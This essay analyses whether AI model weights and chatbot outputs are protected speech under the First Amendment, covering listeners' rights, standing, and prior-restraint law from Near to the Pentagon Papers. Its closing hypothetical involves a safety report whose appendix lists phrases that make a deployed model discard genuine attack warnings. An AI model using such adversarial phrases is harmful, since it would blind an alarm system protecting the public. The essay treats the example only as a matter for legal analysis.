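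The third step is harder to extend to weights. A social media feed shows users the posts that the platform selected, but people who download weights don't see the training text. Weights are closer to what someone has learned from reading an anthology than to the anthology. The Florida and Texas laws also interfered with the platforms' selection, whereas a rule against releasing dangerous weights would leave the developer free to select the same text and publish it.

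### Music files and other unreadable speech

Paradis's fourth step does answer the simplest objection, that weights are only numbers. A compact disc holds 44,100 numbers for every second of each stereo channel, and no musician could read the tune from a printout of them, but a ban on selling the disc would still be a ban on music. In a passage that the Center for Democracy & Technology quotes, the *Corley* court similarly reasoned that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be speech, and no more incomprehensible than Sanskrit is to people who haven't studied it.

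In both examples, though, decoding gives back what someone put in, whether the band's music or the novelist's sentences. By contrast, no program can turn the spam filter's three numbers back into the thousands of sorted messages that trained it. A large language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text, but people mostly download weights to get new text that the developer has never seen.

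Paradis admits that language models abstract from their data far more than file compression does, and that they generally don't convey discrete ideas the way a sentence does. But he argues that the Supreme Court has never made strict scrutiny depend on a discrete or even an intelligible idea. Instrumental music has no literal meaning, and a law regulating it still gets strict scrutiny.

He is right that speech needs no clear message, but music is a poor comparison for model weights. The Third Circuit noted that a musical score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive. Weights often have purely functional uses. The same model may write a sonnet for one user and break into a computer network for another, and a spam filter only sorts mail.

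Paradis makes a better argument when he compares a model to a picture. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC, so the weights encode a point of view. He also describes how Chinese regulators audit training data and test models' answers to make sure they express approved ideas. A government that wants to control ideas has good reason to target models, which is a serious argument for giving them some protection. Someone who trains a model on one network's transcripts to show how that network sees the world has a decent claim to be speaking. The makers of a general-purpose model have a weaker claim, because they want it to discuss nearly anything, including views they reject.

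A developer could also argue that weights are information and that sharing information is speech. The Supreme Court said something close to that in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. The Third Circuit dismissed the remark as dictum, a comment the decision did not depend on, and thought code was more like an aeronautical chart. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit had compared such charts to a compass and contrasted them with a book about mushrooms. Rozenshtein similarly argues that even if the First Amendment protects raw readings from a seismograph, people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

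The chart cases are a weak basis for censorship, however. The courts let crash victims sue over faulty charts, but did not decide that the government may ban accurate ones. *Winter* was also a private suit, in which people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the book's publisher.

### What researchers can now read

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein themselves mention that leading experts had begun to interpret a medium-sized model, although it took them months and a great deal of computing power. The claim that nobody can read weights is therefore too strong.

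Much of the difficulty concerns neurons, the units in a network that each use weights to combine many inputs into one number. On the standard view, a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by studying neurons one by one. Instead, they often run the model and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match recognisable concepts, such as a particular city or a mistake in a program.

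A court should therefore not accept that weights are gibberish. But legibility alone does not make something speech. Biologists can work out what many genes do, yet nobody thinks a genome is a message to biologists. Bernstein wrote Snuffle for other people to read, but nobody writes weights for that purpose. A researcher who learns what a neuron does has much better tools than the person taking apart Kerr's padlock, but is doing the same kind of thing.

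The research helps developers more under the Third Circuit's test, which looks at how people use a file. Suppose a university group publishes a paper on the neurons of a small model and posts the weights so that other researchers can check the findings. The group is using the weights to communicate, much as Bernstein used his programs. A company that posts weights for customers to run is not using them to communicate, even if the two files look alike. The government could largely meet the researchers' objection by exempting research from its rule, but the exemption would not help the company.

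### Choices that people make and choices left to training

Developers shape their models' behaviour on purpose, which also weakens the argument that nobody writes weights. They write documents setting out how a model should behave and train it to match. Frazier regards these documents as the most powerful point of influence in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on intended values. The documents are plainly speech, but it is less clear whether training a model to follow them makes its weights speech too.

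Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* is the best available guide. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, she imagined a platform where people decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm deletes most of the posts without human review, because it only carries out what people chose. She thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever that user will probably like.

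Barrett then turned to AI, in lines quoted in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content, and a language model decides what counts as hateful. She left the question open. Her doubts matter more than those in most concurrences because, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full.

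Illinois used the distinction in its case against TikTok, alleging that the company's recommendation algorithm is designed only to keep users engaged, regardless of what the videos are about. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication, TikTok's First Amendment defence failed at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when a court takes the state's allegations as true.

Training a language model involves both kinds of choice. Suppose a developer decides that its model should never flatter users, writes thousands of sample conversations, and trains the model on them until it stops. People made that choice and training carried it out, as in Barrett's first example. But a model learns most of what it knows by being trained to predict text, and nobody decides how it will represent Portuguese grammar or the structure of a computer network. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein mention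 that ChatGPT can accurately describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject that OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. It is hard to call that description the engineers' expression.

A judge should ask whether the government's order interferes with a choice that people made about expression. An order to make the model flatter users would interfere, as would a ban on models with a certain political outlook. An order barring a model's release because it can break into networks would not, since it would apply regardless of the model's personality or outlook. That order would also keep the developer from distributing the personality it had trained into the weights, but *O'Brien* allows this kind of incidental burden if it is no greater than necessary. The developer could still publish the document that describes the personality.

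### One developer, four releases

Suppose a company in Ohio trains a language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It posts four things on its website: a paper explaining the method, the training code with comments, the weights, and a compiled program that runs the model. The Commerce Department orders the company to take all four down because criminals could use them to break into networks.

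The company's claim is strongest for the paper. The paper consists of words, and the government objects to what readers will learn from it, so the order must survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research, but they expect the First Amendment to cover both.

The training code is speech in Ohio under *Junger*, and the judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, the company would first have to show that the code communicates ideas. The comments in the code would help a great deal with this because only people read them.

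The claim for the weights is much weaker. Most people who download the weights will run them without looking inside, and the company would struggle to name an idea that the weights convey and the paper does not. Its best evidence would be its choices about the training text, along with testimony from researchers who study the file. That might persuade a judge that the release is partly expressive, which would lead to intermediate scrutiny. The company could also say that it posted the weights to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply, but he expects the government to win if it has an important interest unrelated to speech and restricts no more than it needs to. To get strict scrutiny of an order aimed at hacking, the company would probably have to persuade the judge of all four steps in Paradis's argument.

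The compiled program is harder to place. Its claim is stronger than that of the weights in one respect, because a person wrote the source code and the compiler only translated it. *Corley* also treated object code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. But hardly anyone will read this program, and the company can publish the source code for those who want to learn from it. An order against only the compiled version would therefore do little to limit what the company can communicate, so the program probably comes last.

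The weights are harder to rebuild. Even with the paper and the training code, another laboratory would need the same data and expensive hardware to get a similar model. The company would say that the order deprives researchers of something they can't replace. The government would want the order mainly because criminals can't easily replace the weights either. Both points are true, and they affect how much research the order blocks and how much harm it prevents. A judge can weigh those effects only after deciding that the First Amendment applies.

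The ranking also depends on the government's reason. If the department had ordered the company to take down every model that produces criticism of the President, along with the papers and code behind it, the company would have a strong case on all four items. Even the lawyers who deny that weights are speech think a law against such criticism would be invalid.

A judge may be able to avoid ranking the four items. The judge could assume that the First Amendment covers the weights, as Judge Richey did with the disk in *Karn*, and apply intermediate scrutiny but, unlike Richey, require evidence of harm. That is probably the best course for a first case. It would leave open whether the First Amendment covers weights, which Vagle still considered unsettled in October 2026, but the government would have to prove what the model can do.

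## Counting the rights of people who use a model

A judge who decides that weights are not speech still has to consider the rights of the people who use them. Rozenshtein accepts this, although he denies that developers have a general right to distribute weights. He compares a model to a video game. In his view, the object code on the disc is not protected, but the government could not ban the game. A restriction on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model.

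The protection for games comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. Trade groups for the game and software industries had sued before the state could enforce it. California conceded that the First Amendment covers games, and the Court agreed, because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do. The Court was concerned with what the player sees and hears, so nobody had to show that a player could read the disc.

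A model's users can make two First Amendment claims. The first is that they use the model to write. Paper and ink are not speech either, but in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Someone who drafts leaflets with a model could similarly argue that an order against the model takes away a tool they use to speak. Salib, in a *Washington University Law Review* article, would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on such tools.

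The other claim is that users have a right to read what the model produces. *Brown* supports this claim less than it first appears to, because a game's designers wrote its dialogue and plot and their industry brought the case, whereas nobody at an AI company wrote the answer a user receives. Users therefore need a right, independent of the producer's rights, to receive information.

### Mail from Peking and models from Beijing

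The Supreme Court recognised such a right during the Cold War. A 1962 statute told the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days to request it. In 1963 it held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets. He sued instead of returning the card.

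In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make people ask in writing for their mail. Justice William Douglas thought the requirement would deter readers, especially teachers without tenure and people whose jobs depended on a security clearance. Justice William Brennan, concurring, wrote that it did not matter whether the foreign governments behind the mail had First Amendment rights, because the addressees were asserting their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls *Lamont* the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's.

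Sixty years later, the disputed item from China was a file of model weights. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, by training K3 on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List, which names parties that American firms often need a licence to supply.

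Neither measure would easily apply to an American who downloads K3. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company, not downloads from it. A ban under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, could be challenged under that statute's exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The exemption would help K3's users only if weights count as informational materials, which is close to the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. Congress could also repeal the exemption, and users would then have to rely on *Lamont*.

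How far *Lamont* would protect users depends on the government's reason for the ban. If officials banned Chinese models for repeating the Communist Party's account of history, they would be objecting to what Americans might read, as Congress did in 1962. Brennan rejected the argument that the United States may keep out foreign propaganda because the countries sending it censor American material.

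A ban based on K3's alleged origins, or on what it can do to a computer network, would be easier to defend. In *Lamont*, the Court expressly left intact customs officers' power to inspect foreign material for contraband, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it accepted a security reason for acting against a foreign-owned service that millions of Americans used. But the concern about data collection in *TikTok* applies poorly to weights, because a model can run on someone's own computer without sending anything to China.

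Officials might prefer a milder rule that let people download a Chinese model after registering with the Commerce Department. That rule would closely resemble the reply card in *Lamont*. A researcher with a security clearance would have good reason to hesitate before registering. But the government disclaimed any large public interest in the statute in its *Lamont* brief and argued that the card was only an inconvenience, so the decision gives little guidance on how much inconvenience a real danger would justify.

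### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

People wrote the *Peking Review*, but if nobody speaks when a model answers, there may be no speech for the user to have a right to receive. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that large models have no intention to communicate, so almost none of their outputs are speech, and users have at most a weak right to receive them.

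The best-known ruling on this point came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused. In the passage quoted by Courthouse News, she said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, though the outlet reported that she had said large language models are not speech. The company had compared its product to protected media without explaining how they were alike.

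Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an account republished by the Free Speech Center. Dobson Santiago (2026) observes in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the two rulings are in tension, because the company could invoke a right to receive output that the court would not yet call speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will resolve the tension in that case.

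Salib argues that a chatbot's output is nobody's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to express almost any opinion, including ones the developer would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who influence what a child says but are not speaking whenever the child does. The user asked a question to get something they had not thought of. The output is not a corporation's protected speech either, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it.

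Barthold (2026) argues the reverse on two grounds in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. First, the developer makes editorial choices when it selects training text and decides what the model should refuse, and he thinks *Moody* protects those choices. Barthold notes that Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. Second, readers can weigh a text and accept or reject it wherever it came from.

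The Pollock comparison is not enough to support Barthold's argument, because Pollock meant to make that painting, whereas an AI developer usually does not know that a particular conversation is taking place. Salib is more persuasive about who is speaking, at least for ordinary answers that do not reflect a trait the developer deliberately trained into the model.

Barthold's argument about readers is much stronger. Suppose a city forbade residents to look at their own air-quality monitors because the readings embarrassed the mayor. The ban would interfere with people's ability to learn and argue about their city, even though nobody composed the readings. A ban on reading a chatbot's answer about air pollution would do the same. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above Conway's, declined to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not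 a person. That ruling leaves room for Barthold's argument because, as Dobson Santiago notes, it did not address whether someone who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim.

Salib agrees that people have an interest in listening to a model, but he and Barthold differ on how much the government must prove. For restrictions on listening to unprotected speakers, Salib would require only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest. That wording comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court relied on the government's unusually broad power over who may enter the country. An American reading a model's answers at home is much more like Lamont, and such a mild test is hard to reconcile with the decision in his case, which struck down a reply-card requirement. Intermediate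 scrutiny is a more plausible minimum, with strict scrutiny for orders aimed at the ideas in the answers.

Separating those ideas from a product's design can be hard. Dobson Santiago would let courts regulate how a chatbot works, for example by requiring age checks, while protecting the ideas it conveys. But he admits that if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is what the chatbot says. An order to stop a model from giving hacking instructions raises a similar problem, because the government wants to prevent a break-in but can do so only by controlling text.

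Court rulings in 2026 have not settled the matter:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a Minnesota law against apps that generate nude or partly nude images of real people. The company argued that the law covered even images people make of themselves. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the court first refused an emergency order because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and by September it had still not reached the First Amendment question.
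- In August a federal judge refused to block a California law on personalised social media feeds for minors. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports, he treated such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as free speech. Lawyers defending an AI rule may cite this, since chatbots also adapt to their users, but a feed rearranges existing posts and a chatbot supplies new text.
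- A widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### What users lose when one model disappears

Even if a court accepts that users have a right to receive a model's answers, users will find it hard to defeat an order against a single model if they can get similar answers elsewhere. Rozenshtein makes this point about weights. A ban on downloading them would not affect the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude through the companies' servers. Atkinson and colleagues note that, under intermediate scrutiny, courts have also asked whether a rule leaves open "ample alternative channels of communication".

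*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) shows when that argument no longer helps the government. North Carolina made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that admitted children. The state had a very strong interest in protecting children, but the Supreme Court struck the law down, even assuming intermediate scrutiny applied, because it shut people out of so much of modern public life. Barthold thinks a narrower ban might have survived. An order against all language models would resemble North Carolina's law, while an order against one model would be closer to the narrower ban.

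Some users cannot easily switch. A lawyer may want a model that runs on an office computer so that client documents never leave the building. A researcher studying the neurons of K3 needs K3's weights and cannot use another company's chatbot instead. Stout argues that $200-a-month subscriptions are too expensive for protecting billions of devices, whereas free local models could check for phishing and review security logs on that scale. Users like these give a court concrete evidence of how an order would burden them, and may persuade it to require an exemption for research or for models that run on a private network.

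The argument that lawful users have substitutes can also weaken the government's case. According to Stout, even sceptics rated K3 about equal to the best publicly available models of early 2026. If lawful users can easily replace K3, criminals probably can too, and under *Junger* the government would have to show that removing it materially reduces the danger.

The availability of substitutes does not excuse an order aimed at ideas. The government cannot justify closing a newspaper for its opinions by pointing out that readers can buy another one, and the same should apply to a model that officials dislike for its politics.

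### Who can sue when the developer does not

Developers may have reasons to stay out of court. An American company may not want to antagonise an important customer or regulator. Moonshot is in China, and Salib notes that foreigners outside American jurisdiction have no First Amendment rights. *The Once and Future Fable 5* quotes a post written during the dispute over Fable by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, asking who outside the laboratories has standing to sue.

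To have standing, a user must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. Lamont met that requirement because the Post Office was holding a magazine addressed to him. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising prescription prices, although no pharmacist joined them as a plaintiff. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) attributes part of the constitutional injury to AI users, such as a patient asking about a diagnosis or a tenant asking about her legal rights.

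Users will need more than a general interest in AI to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about federal pressure on social media companies, the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over the censorship of other speakers merely because they wanted to hear those speakers. It required a concrete, specific connection between listener and speaker. A paying customer who lost access on the day of the order has such a connection to the developer, as does a laboratory halfway through a study of the model, but someone who might have tried the model one day does not.

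The user must also show that winning would restore access. This is simple when the weights remain on a foreign website and only the ban blocks access to them. It is harder when an American developer has withdrawn a model from its own servers, because the user's right against the government does not oblige the company to sell anything. The developer could largely solve this problem, without suing, by stating that it would resume service if the court lifted the order.

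Businesses between the developer and the public can sue too. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a bookseller challenged a law that made him criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if he did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court let him rely on his customers' access to books in making that challenge. A website that hosts weights, or a cloud company that runs a foreign model for American customers, is in a similar position. *Brown* shows that trade associations can also bring such cases.

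Officials may try to end a user's suit by granting what the user wants. After Lamont sued, the Post Office treated his complaint as a request for communist propaganda and stopped detaining his mail, and the trial court dismissed his case as moot. His claim survived only because the Post Office began requiring a separate request for each item while his appeal was pending. An agency could do the same to a single researcher by granting a personal exemption, so users would be safer suing as a group whose members need the model for different purposes.

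## Judging a ban on publication: the Pentagon Papers case

A written report is plainly speech, while it is unclear whether model weights or a chatbot's answers are. When the government asks a judge to stop a report's publication, the judge can therefore go straight to the law of prior restraint. The modern form of that law began with a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet.

### Near and the troopship

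In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near and Howard Guilford published nine issues of *The Saturday Press* in Minneapolis. They wrote that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, that the police chief took part in graft, and that the mayor and the county attorney were doing too little about it. The county attorney sued under a 1925 Minnesota law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The state did not have to prove the articles false. To save his paper, Near had to prove that they were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends. The judge banned him from publishing any such newspaper again, and he could be jailed for a year if he broke the ban.

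In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law as Minnesota had applied it to Near. The vote was five to four, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The dissenters thought a prior restraint was a rule requiring an official's approval before printing, like the old English licensing of the press, and not a judge's order against a paper already in circulation. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, an overview by the CECC, a US government commission, explains that the majority saw no practical difference. Near could avoid jail only by clearing each future issue with the judge.

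Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion left the police chief free to sue Near for libel. Hughes relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that liberty of the press meant nobody could stop a publication in advance, although its author might be held liable afterwards. Hughes also accepted that the Constitution must protect more than Blackstone's rule did, since freedom from censors would mean little if the government could punish harmless writing.

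Judges treat a prior restraint, even one that only delays publication, as worse than a prison sentence afterward. In a prosecution, the public has already read the material and can judge whether the secret deserved protection. The court can look at what happened after publication instead of relying on a forecast, and a jury has to agree to convict. A judge can issue an injunction without a jury, and someone who disobeys it can usually be punished even if a higher court later finds it unlawful. In *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a ban on reporting a murder suspect's confession before trial, saying that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. This contrast can be overstated, because a publisher facing ten years in prison may decide never to publish.

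Hughes allowed some exceptions. He wrote in *Near* that nobody would question the government's power in wartime to prevent publication of troopships' sailing dates or the number and location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. These exceptions were dicta because none affected Near's case, but later judges have treated the troopship example as the model of a lawful prior restraint. An enemy who read the sailing date could quickly send a submarine, and convicting the editor afterwards would not save anyone on board.

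### Seventeen days in June 1971

On June 13, 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The study filled 47 volumes, and nothing in it was more recent than 1968. The *Washington Post* soon had a copy too. The Justice Department sued both newspapers to stop them from publishing more. It cited no statute authorising an injunction, and argued instead that the President's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces entitled him to one whenever publication threatened "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest.

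In his dissent in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), Justice John Marshall Harlan described how quickly the litigation moved. Judge Murray Gurfein heard the *Times* case in New York on June 18 and refused an injunction the next day. In Washington, Judge Gerhard Gesell began hearing the *Post* case at 8 a.m. on June 21 and ruled for the newspaper before 5 p.m. On June 23, the appeals court in Washington sided with the *Post*, and the appeals court in New York sent the *Times* case back for more evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court heard both cases on June 26, less than two hours after the last briefs arrived, and decided them on June 30. Temporary court orders held up publication for most of that time.

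The newspapers won by six votes to three. The Court's opinion is unsigned and three paragraphs long. In it, the Court repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government must justify it, and agreed with the lower courts that the government had not done so. The Court did not explain what the government would have had to prove, so a judge has to look for that in the nine separate opinions.

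### Six votes and several reasons

Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment barred any injunction against publishing the news. Justice William Brennan would have allowed one only if the government alleged and proved that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He suggested that the government might also be able to block information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime. He thought the government needed such proof even for a temporary order, so he considered every order that had delayed the newspapers unconstitutional.

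Justice Potter Stewart wrote the test that lawyers quote most often. He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that releasing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". His test covers more kinds of harm than Brennan's, which is limited to war and comparable disasters, but the word "surely" still makes it very strict. Justice Byron White, who joined Stewart's opinion, was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests, yet he voted for the newspapers. Mark and Scher use Stewart's three adjectives as their standard for secrecy rules on AI research but leave out "surely", which makes the government's task look easier than Stewart made it.

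White's opinion in *New York Times*, which Stewart joined, relied more on what Congress had done. Congress had passed criminal laws against revealing certain secrets, but had not authorised courts to stop newspapers from printing them. In 1917 it had removed from the Espionage Act a provision that would have given the President broad power to forbid publishing defence information in wartime. White would not approve an injunction on this evidence, at least without a statute that expressly allowed one and set proper limits. Justice Thurgood Marshall rested his vote almost entirely on the lack of authorisation from Congress. He noted that Congress had also rejected a 1957 proposal to make it a crime to disclose classified information, and he thought courts should not give the President a power that Congress had refused him.

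The three dissenters, Harlan, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun, objected to the haste. Burger complained that no judge in the case knew all the facts, and that the *Times* had spent months studying the documents and then demanded an answer within days. Harlan also argued that a court should check only that the subject fell within the President's power over foreign relations and that the head of the relevant department had personally decided that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. He thought judges should not then reconsider how much harm was likely, because they have neither the training nor the information to do so.

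The complaint about haste has some merit, since judges were ruling on documents they had barely read. But Harlan's remedy goes much too far. It could let the official who had bought a weapon decide whether a newspaper story that the weapon did not work was too dangerous to publish.

### Reading a ruling without a majority opinion

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), judges usually interpret a split decision by the narrowest ground that supports the result. On that reading, the case holds only that, without a statute authorising an injunction, the government loses unless it proves something like the damage Stewart described. A judge should not treat Brennan's stricter version as binding, because he wrote only for himself.

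The ruling leaves open the possibility of an injunction against a more dangerous disclosure. If the *Times* had been about to print the position of a troopship at sea, the government would have won even if no statute applied. Brennan would have accepted an injunction, Stewart and White probably would have too, and the three dissenters would almost certainly have joined them, giving the government six of the nine votes.

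The government might have won on the same evidence in 1971 if Congress had authorised injunctions against publishing defence secrets, although such a statute would not have removed the First Amendment problem. Marshall's main objection would have disappeared. White had expressly left that situation open, and Stewart had written that courts would have to decide whether such a law was constitutional. With three dissenters on its side, the government would have needed only two votes from Marshall, White and Stewart. A federal judge faced a request backed by a statute eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive*.

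*New York Times* also left the government free to prosecute after publication. White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts that could not justify an injunction. Stewart joined that opinion, and Burger and Blackmun broadly agreed with this part of it, so four of the nine justices were openly receptive to prosecution. White pointed to two laws, neither of which required proof of grave and irreparable injury. One prohibited publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. The other, a broader section of the Espionage Act, covered documents "relating to the national defense" and carried up to ten years in prison.

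Douglas disagreed about the broader section, which punishes someone who "communicates" a document. He pointed out that Congress had used "publish" in neighbouring sections when it meant publishing. The Court did not settle the argument, and the government never charged either newspaper. The government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the study, but a judge dismissed that case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

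### Teaching peaceful methods to a terrorist group

The government did much better in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated a terrorist organisation. Support includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting an insurgency in Turkey, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. It sued because it feared prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid both kinds of teaching, as SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* records.

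Part of the reasoning helps speakers. The government wanted the Court to use the *O'Brien* test, arguing that the statute regulated conduct. Chief Justice John Roberts refused, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The statute barred them from teaching a "specific skill" but not from sharing general knowledge. Roberts wrote that when communicating a message is what triggers a law, the government has to meet a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*. That makes it harder for officials to defend a ban on explaining an AI method by saying they are worried only about what people will do with it.

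The government still met the standard, because the Court gave considerable weight to the factual judgments of Congress and the State Department. Congress had found that any contribution to such groups helps their violence, and a State Department official had sworn an affidavit supporting that finding. Roberts reasoned that the PKK might negotiate to gain time for new attacks, that relief money could pay for weapons, and that outside help lends a group legitimacy. He wrote that the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence" in matters of national security.

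Justice Stephen Breyer thought this was far too generous. In his dissent, reprinted in the ICRC teaching case *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, he argued that unlike money, which can pay for weapons instead of food, a lesson on petitioning the United Nations cannot be converted into anything violent. The government had offered no empirical evidence that it could. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had no stopping point, because almost anyone who speaks for a group helps make it look legitimate.

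Breyer was right that the evidence was thin. The law is also broad. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, says the Carter Center, run by former President Jimmy Carter, committed a crime under the law when it met with Hezbollah to explain what the center's monitors would look for in Lebanon's 2009 elections.

### How the two decisions fit

The main difference is that the *Times* was addressing the public on its own initiative, while the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to work directly with a designated terrorist group. Roberts stressed that the plaintiffs could still write and say anything they liked about the PKK. He added that the Court was not suggesting the government could restrict independent speech, even if it proved that the speech benefited foreign terrorists. The decision also did not extend to support for domestic organisations.

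The legal setting also differed. In 2010 the government was enforcing a criminal statute that Congress had passed after making findings and had later amended to define its terms more narrowly. In 1971 the government was asking judges to stop publication in advance, without a statute authorising this.

An AI developer could therefore commit a crime by holding a private class for members of a designated group on how to use a model, even if the class covered only bookkeeping. Posting the same lesson on a public website would be independent speech. Some cases in between, such as answering a member's technical question by e-mail, are uncertain because the Court declined to say how much coordination turns advocacy into a "service".

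A government lawyer seeking a prior restraint would still quote *Humanitarian Law Project* on deference. The best answer is that a judge can respect an official's knowledge of foreign groups without lowering the standard of proof. An official may be well placed to say that an enemy wants certain information, but Stewart's test requires the judge to find that releasing it will surely cause immediate and irreparable damage. An "informed judgment" that it might cause such damage is what Brennan called surmise. In *Humanitarian Law Project* itself, the Court said that courts do not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

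### A safety report that embarrasses the government

Suppose a federal agency uses a company's AI model to sort warnings about possible attacks on power stations. The company tests the model and finds that it misses one serious warning in twelve. It tells the agency in March, and the agency keeps using the model. In June the company prepares a report for its website. The report gives the error rate, describes the warnings that the agency ignored, and lists, in an appendix, exact phrases that make the model discard a genuine warning. The agency asks a court to ban the whole report, arguing that it would damage public confidence, annoy allies and help attackers.

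The judge should start by asking which passages the agency considers dangerous. Even in 1971 the government eventually focused on a limited set of documents, and Blackmun, who dissented, was willing to let the newspapers publish the rest. The passages about the agency's conduct would embarrass it, but they are very close to the criticism of officials that *Near* protected. Damaged confidence and annoyed allies would not justify a ban either. The newspapers won in 1971 even though Blackmun feared that publishing the papers would make it harder for American diplomats to negotiate.

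The appendix is different, because an attacker could use the phrases straight away. To stop the company from publishing it, the agency would need evidence on each part of Stewart's test:

- To show that the damage is certain, the agency could give the appendix to a team of its own testers, who would then have to get false messages past the deployed system, not just past a laboratory copy. It would also need evidence that a real attacker is ready to do the same.
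- To show that the damage is direct, it would need to trace how a missed alarm leads to a power station failing, including any human checks or backup alarms that would normally catch the mistake.
- To show that the damage is immediate, it would need to prove that an attack could happen before the agency can repair the model or switch it off. Logs and repair schedules would be better evidence than a general statement that the threat is urgent.
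- To show that the damage is irreparable, it would need evidence of likely deaths or of destruction that nobody can put right later. The cost of replacing the software would not count.

The government should also show that a ban would work. If other researchers have already published the phrases, an order against one company would not keep them secret. Justice White made a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, since too many people already had them.

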